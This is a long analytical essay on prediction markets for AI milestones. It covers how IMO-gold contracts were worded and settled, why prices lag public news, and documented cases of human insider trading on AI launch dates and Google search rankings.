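Polymarket opened a contract on the 2026 Olympiad in November 2025, with the same two outside bodies and almost the same wording as the old contract. By January, traders in the old contract had shown how they interpreted those rules. The new price would probably start low and stay low unless a public model came close to winning the prize.

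A Yes share in Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* cost 73 cents in mid-May 2026, according to Orrery's *The market moved*, and 82 cents on 12 June, according to Struct. A copy of the market's page from 23 August, after the contest, showed 15% at the top and 22% further down.

The price probably fell because traders in June were betting on the headline and traders in August had read the rules. Someone who saw only the prices might think AI had done badly in the exam, but private models had already reached gold the year before, and a drop of 60 points or more is hard to explain by anything that happened to AI mathematics over the summer. The June buyers may also have expected a public model to take the AIMO prize and later given up on it. The contract still had four months to run in August, so 15% may have been a fair price for the chance that one still would.

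Hardly anyone was there to correct the June price. Only 99 people had traded by then, for about $6,000 in total. In the week before 12 June, one account made seven purchases of "No" contracts at 18 cents each, spending a total of about $13. At the August prices those contracts were worth between $55 and $60. The gain of about $45 was an excellent return, but too little for anyone to make a living from reading contract terms.

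### When the answer arrives

Settlement lag also depends on wording, and it differs between yes and no outcomes. Under Kalshi's Olympiad terms, a contract expires at the first 10 a.m. in New York after someone wins one of the prizes, and settles no later than the next day unless the exchange opens a review. A yes therefore settles within about two days of the win. If nobody wins, the contract stays open until its deadline, so a no can take a year to settle.

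A contract on whether something will happen by a deadline can settle early only if it happens, so checking the record too soon can mislead. Suppose an exchange lists 100 independent contracts in January, each priced at 40 cents with a deadline of 31 December. The prices are accurate, so 40 of the claims come true, spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, 20 contracts have settled, all as yes. A researcher who scored only those 20 would conclude that traders had badly underestimated AI. Waiting until the deadline and scoring all 100 contracts avoids this error.

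Waiting improves the evidence for most events, but it weakens the evidence from a test with published questions, because a model trained later may have seen the answers. A trader on Manifold pointed out that Olympiad solutions appear online almost the next day. This is why Christiano gave the benefit of the doubt to any attempt made within a week of the contest and promised to grow more suspicious after that.

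The creator of the market on publicly accessible models settled it as "no" on 29 July, after the independent testing project MathArena found that no available model came close to gold. A trader objected that a new paper claimed a gold-level result from Google's public Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for more time so that people could try cleverer instructions. The creator refused, saying that the researchers had given the model hints and that people who know the solutions tend to steer a model towards them, even unintentionally. But he offered to pay "yes" bettors twice their lost winnings if instructions that reached gold on the 2025 problems also reached gold, or came close, in 2026 with the same models.

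Some questions accept attempts made after the contest. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics* (qumeric, 2022) asked Metaculus forecasters about the equivalent programming contest. The question resolved to 3 February 2025, months before that year's contest and nearly ten months earlier than the community had forecast, so the result must have come from an earlier set of problems or from a test outside the contest. A trader in the Christiano and Yudkowsky market said that a Metaculus question about the programming Olympiad allowed new models to attempt the latest past contest, provided they hadn't seen the problems. That rule gets an answer sooner, but it relies on the company's word about what was in the training data.

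The public-model condition also changes the timing. In a copy from March 2025, Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* had a median date of 21 November 2025, with the middle half of the forecast running from June 2025 to August 2026. Since there is no Olympiad in November, the median seems to reflect when forecasters expected a laboratory to release a good enough model more than when they expected one to exist.

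### Leaderboards, and claims about general AI

Contracts on who leads a ranking don't have to define a medal, but they need other rules. When the top models on Arena are as close as they were in May 2026, a tie on the settlement date is quite possible. If the rules break ties alphabetically, a tie between Anthropic and xAI settles in Anthropic's favor even though its model scored no higher. The rules also have to specify the hour when the ranking is checked and whether the score with or without Arena's style adjustment counts.

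A benchmark's owner may correct or withdraw it before the deadline. The exchange could then settle on the last published score, switch to a successor, or cancel the contract and return the stakes. Each choice rewards different traders, so the rules should specify one in advance. Kalshi's Olympiad terms cover a related case by ignoring any revision made after the contract expires. Under the same rule, if a benchmark's owner found an error in the test a month after expiry, the payouts would stand and the market's record would keep the wrong answer. That is sensible for settling bets, but someone measuring progress would want to use the corrected score.

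General AI is harder to word than any of these, because nobody agrees on what it is. Metaculus handles this by replacing the idea with a list of tests. Its question on "weakly general" AI asks for a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation, of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize
- score at least 90% on a set of sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to
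- match the top quarter of candidates on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such papers
- explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The question about the first full "general AI system" is more demanding. A system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, score at least 75% in every subject of a broad knowledge test with a 90% average, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

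These lists make the question possible to settle, but the date then depends on the last criterion to be met. If a system had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of four criteria, it would have only a 66% chance of meeting all four. As with the Olympiad, the forecast also depends partly on whether anyone will try. A laboratory has little commercial reason to limit a model's SAT practice to ten exam papers or test it on an old video game, and the Loebner Prize contest has stopped running.

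A contract on whether a named company will announce that it has achieved general AI is easier to settle, since a press release is enough. But the company chooses what the term means and when to use it, and it may have commercial reasons to announce early or never. A rise in the price could mean that traders expect better models or just that they expect the company to be more willing to make the claim.

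### Who decides

When a question's wording is ambiguous, someone has to decide how it settles. On Manifold, that is usually the person who wrote the question, as with the one about publicly accessible models. On Kalshi, an employee decides, and the Olympiad terms let the exchange start a review before settlement at its sole discretion. On Polymarket, disputes go to holders of the UMA cryptocurrency.

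Voters on the losing side of a UMA vote forfeit their stakes, so each voter tries to guess how the others will vote. Astral Codex Ten argues that the true answer is the natural one for everybody to guess, and that UMA holders have another reason to choose it, since their currency would lose value if people stopped trusting the votes. This should work well when the true answer is obvious, but it gives much less protection when voters have to guess how others will read a phrase, such as whether "gets a gold medal" includes a gold-level score.

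Astral Codex Ten identifies only one case in which the vote itself failed. Traders had bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. In February the voters decided that an apparent agreement did not count. In March a group of traders holding yes shares waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting. They then flooded the system with requests to settle the market as yes, based on the February agreement, and won the vote. A thinly traded AI contract with a technical question that few voters understand would presumably be easier to attack, though there would be much less money to win.

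Ordinary words in a contract, such as "live" or "release", can cause as much trouble as bad faith. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a dispute over whether Polymarket would launch its American exchange before the end of the year. In November the company opened it to a small group of testers. Traders disagreed about whether this made it "live", and the question went to a vote. AI companies also release models gradually. Google said its Olympiad model would go first to trusted testers, including mathematicians, and later to paying subscribers. A contract on the model's "release" could reasonably settle on either date.

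Kalshi and Polymarket presumably named outside prize bodies to avoid this sort of argument. Whether XTX Markets has awarded $5 million is a plain fact that no employee or voter has to interpret. But the resulting contract was about a prize for public models, while its title was about AI winning gold. Manifold's market was closer to what people wanted to know, but its traders spent months arguing about what two men would say.

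A better wording has been possible since the 2025 contest, when the Olympiad's coordinators officially graded AI entries for the first time. A new contract could settle as yes if they confirm, within a month of the 2027 contest, that any AI reached the gold threshold under the human time limits, whether or not its code is public. The same rule applied to 2025 would have counted Google's result but not OpenAI's, which was announced two days earlier and graded by people the company chose.

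## Why prices move late after public news

A contract's price can be out of date even when the contract is perfectly worded. Suppose a company publishes a score that should raise the chance of some claim from 30% to 80%, and every bettor reads the announcement that morning. The price may still be well below 80 cents that evening, and in a betting pool the odds may lag for months. Much of this delay comes from how the stakes work and would happen even if every bettor understood the news perfectly.

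### Old stakes in a pool

The betting pool in the earlier example had $300 on yes and $700 on no, for an implied probability of 30%. Nobody can withdraw a stake, so the odds can catch up with the news only if people add money on yes. If they add x dollars, the yes share becomes

(300 + x) / (1,000 + x)

which reaches 80% when x is $2,500. That is two and a half times everything staked before the news. A pool ten times the size would need $25,000, so the more people bet beforehand, the harder the odds are to shift afterwards. On an exchange, one small trade at 80 cents can bring the last price up to date, provided the owners of cheaper offers have withdrawn them.

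It is unclear who would bet the $2,500, since each new dollar on yes lowers the payout on every other dollar on yes. If only one bettor has noticed the announcement, her expected profit is highest when she stakes about $617. That earns her $253 on average and leaves the yes share at 57%. If she bet more, the lower payout on her first $617 would cost her more than the extra stake would earn.

She also has a reason to wait. A pool pays her the final odds no matter when she bets, so betting early doesn't lock in a low price as it would on an exchange, and it tips off everyone watching. Suppose she has only $100. If she bets it in the last minute, yes pays $2.75 per dollar, which is worth $2.20 on average if yes has an 80% chance. If she bets it in June and others copy her until yes holds 80% of the pool, each dollar is worth $1 on average and she gains nothing. A pool that closes in December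 could therefore show 30% all summer even though every informed bettor knew yes was more likely than that.

A bettor rich enough to move the odds alone might bet early to deter rivals who know the same thing. But if the informed bettors all wait, each bets without seeing what the others know. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects*, mention their earlier models of pools, in which bettors cannot use the information in the final odds. Those models produce the favourite-longshot bias, so a pool's closing odds can be wrong even when they are up to date.

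### Limited budgets

Most of the 2014 paper is about exchanges, where prices can also move too little. In its simplest model, traders bet everything they have, as in Manski's. They all see the same news and agree on how strong it is, and differ only in what they believed beforehand.

In a hypothetical market, 100 traders have $1 each, and their beliefs are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The price starts at 50 cents, so fifty traders buy yes, fifty buy no, and each side gets 100 contracts. News then arrives that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. An observer who began at 50% should now believe the claim is 80% likely, because odds of 1 to 1 have become 4 to 1.

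At 80 cents, however, the fifty optimists can afford only 62.5 yes contracts between them, while the fifty pessimists can afford 250 no contracts at 20 cents each. Each yes contract must be matched with a no contract, so the price has to fall until enough pessimists switch to buying yes. It settles at 67 cents, where 67 traders buy 100 yes contracts and 33 traders buy 100 no contracts. The trader who is undecided at that price put the probability at 33% before the news and 67% after it.

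With beliefs spread this way, the odds implied by the price move only to the square root of what they should be, so they go from 1:1 to 2:1 instead of 4:1. The shortfall depends on how much people disagree. By Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula, the same news would take the price to 74% if beliefs were bunched fairly closely around the middle, but only to 61% if they were mostly near the extremes. Opinions about AI are often near the extremes, so the shortfall should matter more for a contract on general AI than for one on next month's leaderboard.

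Removing the limit only partly corrects the price. If the traders follow the Kelly rule and have equal wealth, the price is the average of their updated beliefs, which is 72% in the example. A case with two traders shows why it stays below 80%. Their initial beliefs are 10% and 90%, which average 50%. After the news, they believe 31% and 97%. The average rises only to 64% because the optimist, already at 90%, could move up by at most 10 points.

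The result depends on traders being limited in how many dollars they can invest. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that capping the number of contracts per trader instead would remove the problem, because a higher price would no longer reduce how many contracts optimists can buy. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a university exchange, caps each trader's investment at $500. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket are limited by how much money they have and how much they are willing to risk.

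In the model, the price moves immediately but not far enough. It jumps to 67 cents and stays there until something else happens. But when Ottaviani and Sørensen let news arrive over several rounds, the first move tends to be followed by another in the same direction, with a partial reversal in the longer run. On a chart, this looks much like traders taking weeks to accept an announcement.

### Money tied up for years

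Suppose a claim has a 95% chance of coming true, but the contract won't settle for three years. A trader who wants to earn 8% a year needs each dollar to grow to 1.08³, or about $1.26. A yes contract will pay 95 cents on average, so she should pay at most 95/1.26, or 75 cents. A no contract will pay 5 cents on average, so she should pay at most 4 cents, which is possible only if yes costs at least 96 cents. If yes costs between 75 and 96 cents, she does better not to trade.

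The general rule comes from Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*. If p is the price and β is the amount to which a dollar must grow by settlement, nobody trades whose belief lies between

1 − (1 − p) × β and p × β

Long-dated prices can stay far too close to 50 cents without anyone having a reason to correct them, because buying a likely outcome ties up far more money than betting against it. For example, a claim with a true chance of 5% could trade anywhere from 4 to 25 cents.

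Kalshi narrows the range by paying 3.50% annual interest on cash and open positions if the average monthly balance is at least $250. The bet itself then has to earn only about 4.5%.

| Time to settlement | Prices nobody corrects, no interest | Prices nobody corrects, 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 93 to 95 cents | 94 to 95 cents |
| 1 year | 88 to 95 cents | 91 to 95 cents |
| 3 years | 75 to 96 cents | 83 to 96 cents |

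The calculation allows the price to be anywhere in the range. If the contract stood at 78 cents when news raised the true chance from 80% to 95%, nobody would earn enough by moving it. If the price is at the bottom of the range, it will climb by about 20 cents over the three years even without news. Someone looking for a steady drift to test whether traders underestimate AI could easily mistake this climb for a series of positive surprises.

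Kalshi began paying interest in October 2024, at 4.05%. Polymarket followed in September 2025, offering 4.00% to "keep long-term pricing accurate", but in March 2026 it was paying this on only 13 markets. All were about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine, so a three-year AI contract there would have earned no interest, and the full range of 75 to 96 cents would have applied.

Maresca (2026) points out in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* that exchanges paying interest calculate it on a position's current value. If someone buys $500 of contracts and the price halves, she earns interest on $250. Unlike someone with a savings account, she also loses the $500 if the bet fails.

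Page and Clemen tested their theory on 1,787 markets from the now-closed exchange Intrade. Events priced at 80 happened 87.4% of the time, and those priced at 20 happened 15.3% of the time. The bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained before settlement, and the time remaining still had a significant effect after they controlled for the market's subject. The bias was largest in politics, where events priced at 20 happened about 11% of the time and those priced at 80 about 93%. Trading volume had no significant effect.

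In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, traders' limited budgets also push prices towards the middle, so the average bias doesn't prove that tied-up money is responsible. The bias also grows with the time left until a market resolves, which is better evidence for that explanation. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, a 2026 study of calibration by subject, cites Page and Clemen's result alongside Rothschild's finding that American election markets were reasonably well calibrated except at extreme probabilities.

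To isolate the effect of waiting, Maresca simulated markets in which language models traded. The markets settled in either four days or two years, with or without interest, and the models always received the same amount of information. He set the true probability himself, so he could measure the error directly. The longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points of bias, compared with about 6 points predicted by theory and the 4.7 to 10.9 points he attributes to Page and Clemen's data. Paying interest removed about 83% of the wait's effect on accuracy. It also raised the share of wealth the models put into the two-year markets from 17% to 62%, compared with 75% in the four-day markets.

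Intrade paid interest at a bank rate on balances above $20,000, but the pricing bias persisted. Page and Clemen suggest that gamblers want their money available for other bets, and that skilled traders lose even more by waiting. A trader who makes 2% on each bet can make over 10% in five bets, so interest of 3.5% a year won't persuade her to tie up her money for three years in a bet on a benchmark. Language models, by contrast, don't get bored and have no sports bets to make while they wait.

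### Fees, thin trading and old offers

Fees and spreads make it unprofitable to trade on small pieces of news. Suppose the best bid for a contract is 48 cents, the best offer is 52, and the fee is 1 cent. A buyer expects to profit only if the contract is worth more than 53 cents. If small pieces of good news raise its fair value from 50 cents by a cent a week, she has no reason to buy for the first three weeks. The price then moves in steps that lag behind the news.

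In a thin market, there may be nobody checking for news. The last traded price is then still the one from before the announcement, as it would have been for the two Arena contracts that went 24 hours without a trade. Traders also have to update the price of each related contract separately. A trader who spots mismatched prices on two Polymarket contracts has to trade both, and Saguillo and colleagues point out that one trade may go through while the other fails.

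More trading should fix this, but it can also delay prices in another way. Traders often leave offers standing unattended. If 10,000 contracts are on offer at 32 cents when the news breaks, informed traders will buy those first, and the last traded price will stay at 32 cents until they have spent $3,200. If the trader who made the offer cancels it in time, the price can jump immediately.

Tetlock (2008), in *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, found signs that standing offers slowed the price's response to news on TradeSports. His program recorded the exchange's order book about every half hour from March 2003 to October 2006, and he studied contracts on one-day sporting and financial events. Standing offers that other traders accepted while news was arriving lost money on average, so the people who had posted them were, in effect, paying traders who knew more.

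Tetlock also found that busy markets were no better calibrated than quiet ones, and that their prices tended to be less informative about the outcome. A market that prices every game at 50 cents can be perfectly calibrated, but it gives no information about who will win. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because sensible traders withdraw their offers when they expect news. To separate them, he looked at changes in trading on unrelated events, such as baseball when he was studying share indices. In four of six tests, greater liquidity made prices significantly less informative. He estimated that a financial contract priced at 75 with a two-point spread would have been priced at 83 with a four-point spread.

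Fees can't explain much of that, because buying and later selling a $10 contract on TradeSports cost at most 8 cents. The tests assume that busy and quiet markets are equally well calibrated, which his other results roughly support. They also concern events that ended the same day, so they provide little evidence about money tied up for years.

Exchanges still want standing offers, and Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* describes daily payments to people who leave offers close to the midpoint. A professional with software can collect the reward and cancel within moments of an announcement. An amateur who places an offer on an AI contract to earn the reward risks being asleep, with the offer still open, when a laboratory on the other side of the world publishes its results.

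### Forecasts nobody has updated

Forecasting platforms also lag, even though they have no offers to cancel and no money tied up, because they still count forecasts that people haven't updated. Suppose 100 people have forecast 30%, news justifies 80%, and 20 of them update to 80%. The average rises only to 40%. A site that shows the median will still show 30% until at least half of them have updated.

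Giving recent forecasts more weight helps. If the 20 new forecasts count three times as much as the old ones, the average becomes 51%, but the median doesn't change because the old forecasts still have 80 of the 140 votes. Heavier weights would move the median, but they would also let a few forecasters who overreact swing the figure whenever a company made a grand claim.

Nothing on the site shows which old forecasts are out of date. Someone who said 30% in March may have read the announcement, decided it was marketing, and seen no need to enter 30% again. Someone else may have forgotten the question. A rule that discounts both forecasts equally will sometimes give too little weight to a considered opinion.

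Inattentive participants are penalized more heavily on an exchange than on a forecasting platform, because anyone who forgets an open offer loses money to the first trader who reads the news. One alert trader with enough money can also move an exchange's price by herself, whereas on a platform her forecast is only one of many.

Stated beliefs are not necessarily worse than prices when both are up to date. In an experiment reported in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019), people trading on geopolitical events had to state their own probability each time they placed a trade. The researchers could then compare a belief and a trade from the same person at the same moment, and they report surprising informational value in "just asking". Keeping stated beliefs up to date is largely a matter of asking again after something has happened, which a platform could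 do by emailing everyone who has forecast a question.

### How fast prices have moved

Football offers the cleanest measurements of how quickly prices respond to news, because everybody learns of a goal at once and knows exactly how it changes the score. But a leading team's price keeps rising as the game goes on, because the other side has less time left to catch up, and this can be mistaken for a slow response to the goal.

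Croxson and Reade (2013), in *Information and efficiency*, tested how quickly betting prices absorb news by studying goals scored just before half-time. There is little other news during the break, so a price that already reflects the goal should stay the same. Prices did so in the 53 matches they studied, which means any delay had ended before the break began. They conclude that prices update "swiftly and fully".

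Prices can take longer to react to political news than to football. During the 2010 British election campaign, a microphone picked up the prime minister, Gordon Brown, calling a voter he had just met a bigoted woman. Vaughan Williams and Reade (2016), in *Prediction Markets, Social Media and Information Efficiency*, compared the timing of reactions on Twitter and the betting exchange Betfair, and found the market's response "somewhat sluggish". Although this is a single incident, the difference from football makes sense, because traders could hear what Brown had said within minutes but had to guess how many votes he would lose.

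Computer programs helped update the prices of financial contracts on TradeSports. Tetlock cites an earlier finding by Zitzewitz that programs placed more than 95% of the orders in its contracts on the Dow Jones share index. Traders also bought and sold the same risks on the large financial exchanges, so new prices spread between the markets within minutes. An AI benchmark has no second market of that size from which a program could copy prices.

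AI announcements vary in how much interpretation they need. When Arena posts a score above 1550, that decides the contract on 1550, and the effect is as clear as that of a goal on a match. A trader with a program watching the page could buy in seconds. But if a laboratory publishes a paper on a new training method, its effect on the chance of general AI by 2032 is at least as hard to judge as the effect of Brown's remark on the vote, and traders might need weeks of argument to reach a considered response.

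Contracts on Arena scores also have a much smaller audience than a televised football match, which thousands of people watch with money at stake. The football result shows that an exchange can respond almost at once when the news is clear and many traders are paying attention, but a contract that perhaps a dozen people have ever traded may not respond as quickly.

### The hindsight objection

A sceptic could say that much of this supposed lag is hindsight. Once a model has passed a test, the earlier signs look obvious and a price of 40 cents looks far too low. But similar signs probably appeared before other models failed, and people don't post complaints about those cases.

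Looking back only at claims that came true distorts the record in the same way as scoring only the contracts that settle early. If 40 cents is the right price the day after a promising announcement, four in ten such claims will come true, and in hindsight each of their contracts will seem to have been priced 60 cents too low after the news was out.

A price can climb slowly even when traders react quickly, because the news may arrive in pieces. A rumour might appear in March, a benchmark score in June and independent confirmation in September, with the price responding promptly to each. Failing to anticipate a result that isn't public yet is also different from reacting late to it. Manifold's Olympiad price, for example, dropped below 50% days before OpenAI announced its gold.

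A fair test of reaction lag in AI contracts would start with a list of announcements chosen before anyone knew how the claims would turn out. For each one, a researcher would record the price just before the news, an hour after it and a week after it. If the price tended to keep moving in its initial direction by more than the fees and the spread, that would be good evidence of a lag. If it was as likely to fall back by the same amount, the first response was about right. Announcements followed by a quiet week would be the most useful because, as at half-time in a match, little further news would arrive to move the price.

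The objection is weaker against the long-horizon results. Maresca points out, as do Page and Clemen, that traders know less about distant events, which makes early prices look poor in retrospect. But ignorance alone should make prices less informative without biasing them. If traders know so little that they price a whole group of claims at 80 cents, 80% of those claims should still come true. On Intrade, 87% did, in a sample that included the claims that failed.

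To rule out hindsight, Page and Clemen also used markets that opened before mid-January 2005 to find the bias, then tested a simple rule on later ones, buying above 50 cents and selling below. The rule earned 9.55% on average. A trader who wanted 25% a year on her money would have gained nothing from it, and a slightly more elaborate rule stopped being profitable for traders who wanted 15%. The prices were predictably wrong, but correcting them was worthwhile only for people content with modest returns.

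Someone who only wants an estimate can correct the price without tying up any money. Based on the Intrade figures, she could read a long-dated price of 80 cents as a probability of about 87%, and 20 cents as about 15%. Those figures come from 2002 to 2007, mostly from sport and politics, so for an AI contract on Kalshi the direction of the adjustment is more reliable than its size.

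## What laboratories know before the market does

Correcting a price for bias can't recover unpublished news. Until the news is published, it can affect the price only through trades by people who already know it.

On the day OpenAI announced its Olympiad score, its researcher Noam Brown wrote that at a frontier laboratory "you usually know where frontier capabilities are months before anyone else" (reproduced in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Brown called the Olympiad result an exception, because it came from recently developed techniques and surprised even many researchers at OpenAI.

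### How many weeks ahead

Laboratories seldom publish the date when they first saw a result, so the delay before markets reflect it can rarely be measured. Four cases from 2025 give a rough figure. In two of them, the only evidence of inside knowledge is a well-timed bet.

| What insiders knew | When they knew | When the public learned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Olympiad score | 15 July at the earliest | 19 July | At most 0.6 weeks |
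| Google's list of the year's top searches | 15 October (alleged) | 4 December | 7.1 weeks |
| Launch date of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | The week before launch (suspected) | 11 December | Up to 1 week, judging by the bets |
| Launch window of Google's Gemini 3 Flash | About 28 November (suspected) | 17 December | 2.7 weeks, judging by the bets |

A bet shows only the latest date by which the bettor could have known, so the last two gaps may have been longer.

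Only the first case concerns what an AI system could do, and that gap was short partly because nobody could attempt the problems before the exam. OpenAI also chose to announce the score at once, although it didn't plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. If it had waited until the release, the gap would have been months long. Brown's estimate is therefore plausible, but none of these cases provides dates that confirm it.

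An information lag, however long, distorts the measured speed of progress only if its length changes. Suppose laboratories are always three months ahead of the public and capability rises by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. The best public score will be about 3.5 points below the laboratories' best, but it will still rise by 14 points a year. If laboratories became more secretive and the lag grew from two months to four over a year, the public would see only ten months of progress in twelve months, or about 11.7 points.

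### The statement on extinction risk

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, was collecting signatures for a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. On 20 May, ten days before publication, someone who knew about it opened three Manifold markets on whether a well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

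Traders with no inside knowledge soon pushed the May market down from its starting price of 50% to 10%. Then several people who had seen the statement, or heard about it from someone who had, began buying yes. The centre asked the market's creator to delete it, because an early leak could have spoiled the press launch. Manifold told him that it had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets. He sold his yes shares and hid the market from the site's listings, but this made people more curious.

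The insiders had little reason to reveal the truth quickly. Some agreed not to buy above 55%, to keep buying cheaply. Others filled the comments with jokes, and some traders came to think the price was high only because of the jokes. One of Manifold's best forecasters was 95% sure somebody had inside information. But the suspected insiders were also buying in the June and July markets, so he guessed the date was still uncertain and estimated the probability of May at 55%. He bet against May and lost more than he won on the other two markets.

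Ten days of inside trading had raised the price from 10% to 59% by the morning of 30 May. A researcher who had signed the statement waited for the web page to go live and, within minutes, bought enough yes in one purchase to raise the price to 92%.

### Launch dates and search rankings

Manifold's traders were playing for mana, and the largest late purchase in the statement market was worth about $1,500. The suspected cases on Polymarket involve much more money, but the evidence about who was trading is weaker.

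OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told staff in early 2026 that the person had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI has not named the employee or described the trades, so outsiders can't tell which prices they affected.

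An analysis in the same report, by the financial data company Unusual Whales, flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts. Gizmodo reports that some were bets on the launch dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) adds that 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. Another new account made over $16,000 by betting in November 2023 that Sam Altman would return as chief executive.

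Anyone can examine these trades, because Polymarket records them on a public blockchain, but the traders use pseudonyms. Searching thousands of accounts for suspicious winners will also turn up some who were just lucky. A Polymarket contract on the launch of Gemini 3.0 had 3,568 traders, according to Struct. If that many people bet on four launches by tossing a coin, about 223 would be right all four times.

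The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that four accounts that had bet on OpenAI releasing a new model by 13 December 2025 made over $13,000 between them when GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th. The accounts may have belonged to employees, friends of employees, or people who had read the rumours.

The evidence on Gemini 3 Flash is similar. In late November the crypto news site ChainCatcher reported that traders gave the model a 9% chance of launching by 15 December and a 91% chance by the 31st. One account had $14,000 on contracts that together paid best if the model launched between those dates, which it did. But the prices already implied an 82% chance of a launch in that period, so by then anyone could have made the same bet without inside information.

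The best-documented case has little to do with AI. In May 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with fraud and money laundering. Its *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he looked up confidential data, bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025, and made about $1.2 million. The bets were on Google's list of the year's most-searched names. According to the CFTC's account, summarised in NICE Actimize's *Prediction Markets, Inside Information and the CFTC*, he viewed the rankings on 15 October and again on 27 November, a week before Google published them.

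Google put him on leave and said that using confidential information to bet broke its policies, according to Analytics Insight's *Crypto News Today*. It also said that he had found the material with a tool available to every employee, so many other employees could have placed the same bets. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. His defence is that he was just gambling, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

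Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* relays reports that the same account had earlier made over $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention Gemini, and a correct guess about a much-discussed launch is weaker evidence of inside knowledge than the 22 correct bets out of 23 on search rankings that Dubach reports.

### Whether inside trading makes prices more accurate

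A trader who knows the answer is the most useful kind to someone who only reads the prices. Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading "should only increase accuracy" and is bad for traders but good for people seeking information. According to an April 2026 Fortune headline, the economist it credits with the theory behind prediction markets calls insider trading the whole point. Hanson's neutrino laboratory was trading on inside information when it bet on its own unpublished result.

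Other people can also learn from an insider's trades. According to ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), some AI trading programs look for signs of insider trading and alert their users to bet in those markets. These alerts spread the information faster if the suspicion is right, but make a lucky gambler look well informed if it is wrong.

Critics reply that insiders drive everyone else away. Suppose a contract is fairly priced at 50 cents, and one trader in ten knows the answer. The other nine are equally likely to buy or sell. A market maker should then put the chance of yes at 55% after seeing someone buy, and at 45% after seeing someone sell. To avoid losing money, she has to sell at 55 cents and buy at 45. If three traders in ten know the answer, her prices become 65 and 35. Someone who has studied the benchmark and thinks the chance is 60% then no longer has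 a reason to trade, so the price doesn't reflect what that person knows.

So far there is little sign that suspected insiders are driving other traders away. Bartlett found that spreads on Kalshi are only modestly wider in contracts about a single company. On Manifold, suspicion of insiders drew more people into the market on the extinction statement, though they were risking only play money.

A separate objection is that leaks can harm the employer, even if they make the market price more accurate. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, said that a leak would have forced the centre to release its statement before the press materials were ready. He thought this would have left the public worse informed overall, even if the market had been more accurate about whether a statement was coming. A company that fears leaks may also tell fewer employees about its results, leaving fewer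 people able to correct the price.

The most troubling objection is that some insiders can change the outcome. Suppose a contract on a launch by 31 December stands at 91 cents, and a manager who can delay the launch buys 100,000 no contracts at 9 cents each. If she delays it by a week, past the deadline, her $9,000 becomes $100,000. If her purchases pushed the price down, they would have made it more accurate, but only because she had made the old price wrong. An insider holding yes contracts might try to rush a model out before its safety tests were finished. No one has been accused of changing an outcome this way in any of the cases involving AI.

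### The rules in late 2026

The CFTC treats insider trading on these exchanges as fraud under section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act and its own Rule 180.1. In the stock market, company insiders owe a duty to shareholders, but an event contract has no shareholders. National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* explains that the offence is therefore misappropriation, which means trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. An OpenAI engineer who bets on an unannounced launch may be breaching a duty to OpenAI. But if OpenAI bet on its own unpublished test score, it would not obviously be breaching a duty to anyone, so Hanson's laboratory might not be breaking this part of the law.

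By October 2026 the CFTC had brought four cases, none about an AI model. The first important ruling came on 26 October, when a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss charges against a soldier accused of betting on the capture of Venezuela's president. Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge agreed the Act covers misappropriation. She left open whether his contracts counted as "swaps", a kind of derivative the Act regulates. His lawyers say they did not, because the payouts depended on geopolitical events. A contract on the launch of a commercial product would probably be harder to exclude on that ground.

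The exchanges have their own rules, some of which may prohibit more than federal law does, according to Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026). Kalshi fined a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 and suspended him for two years over about $4,000 of trades on MrBeast's videos (Fortune, 2026). It has since started requiring traders in some sensitive markets to disclose where they work and set up a whistleblower channel, according to 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026). Polymarket says its own monitoring flagged the Google engineer.

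OpenAI prohibits employees from using its confidential information for personal gain, and its policy explicitly covers prediction markets. Google's confidentiality rules had the same effect in Spagnuolo's case. Other employers' policies may not clearly cover these bets. National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks* advises companies to name prediction markets in their rules and lists product release dates among the information that employees might exploit.

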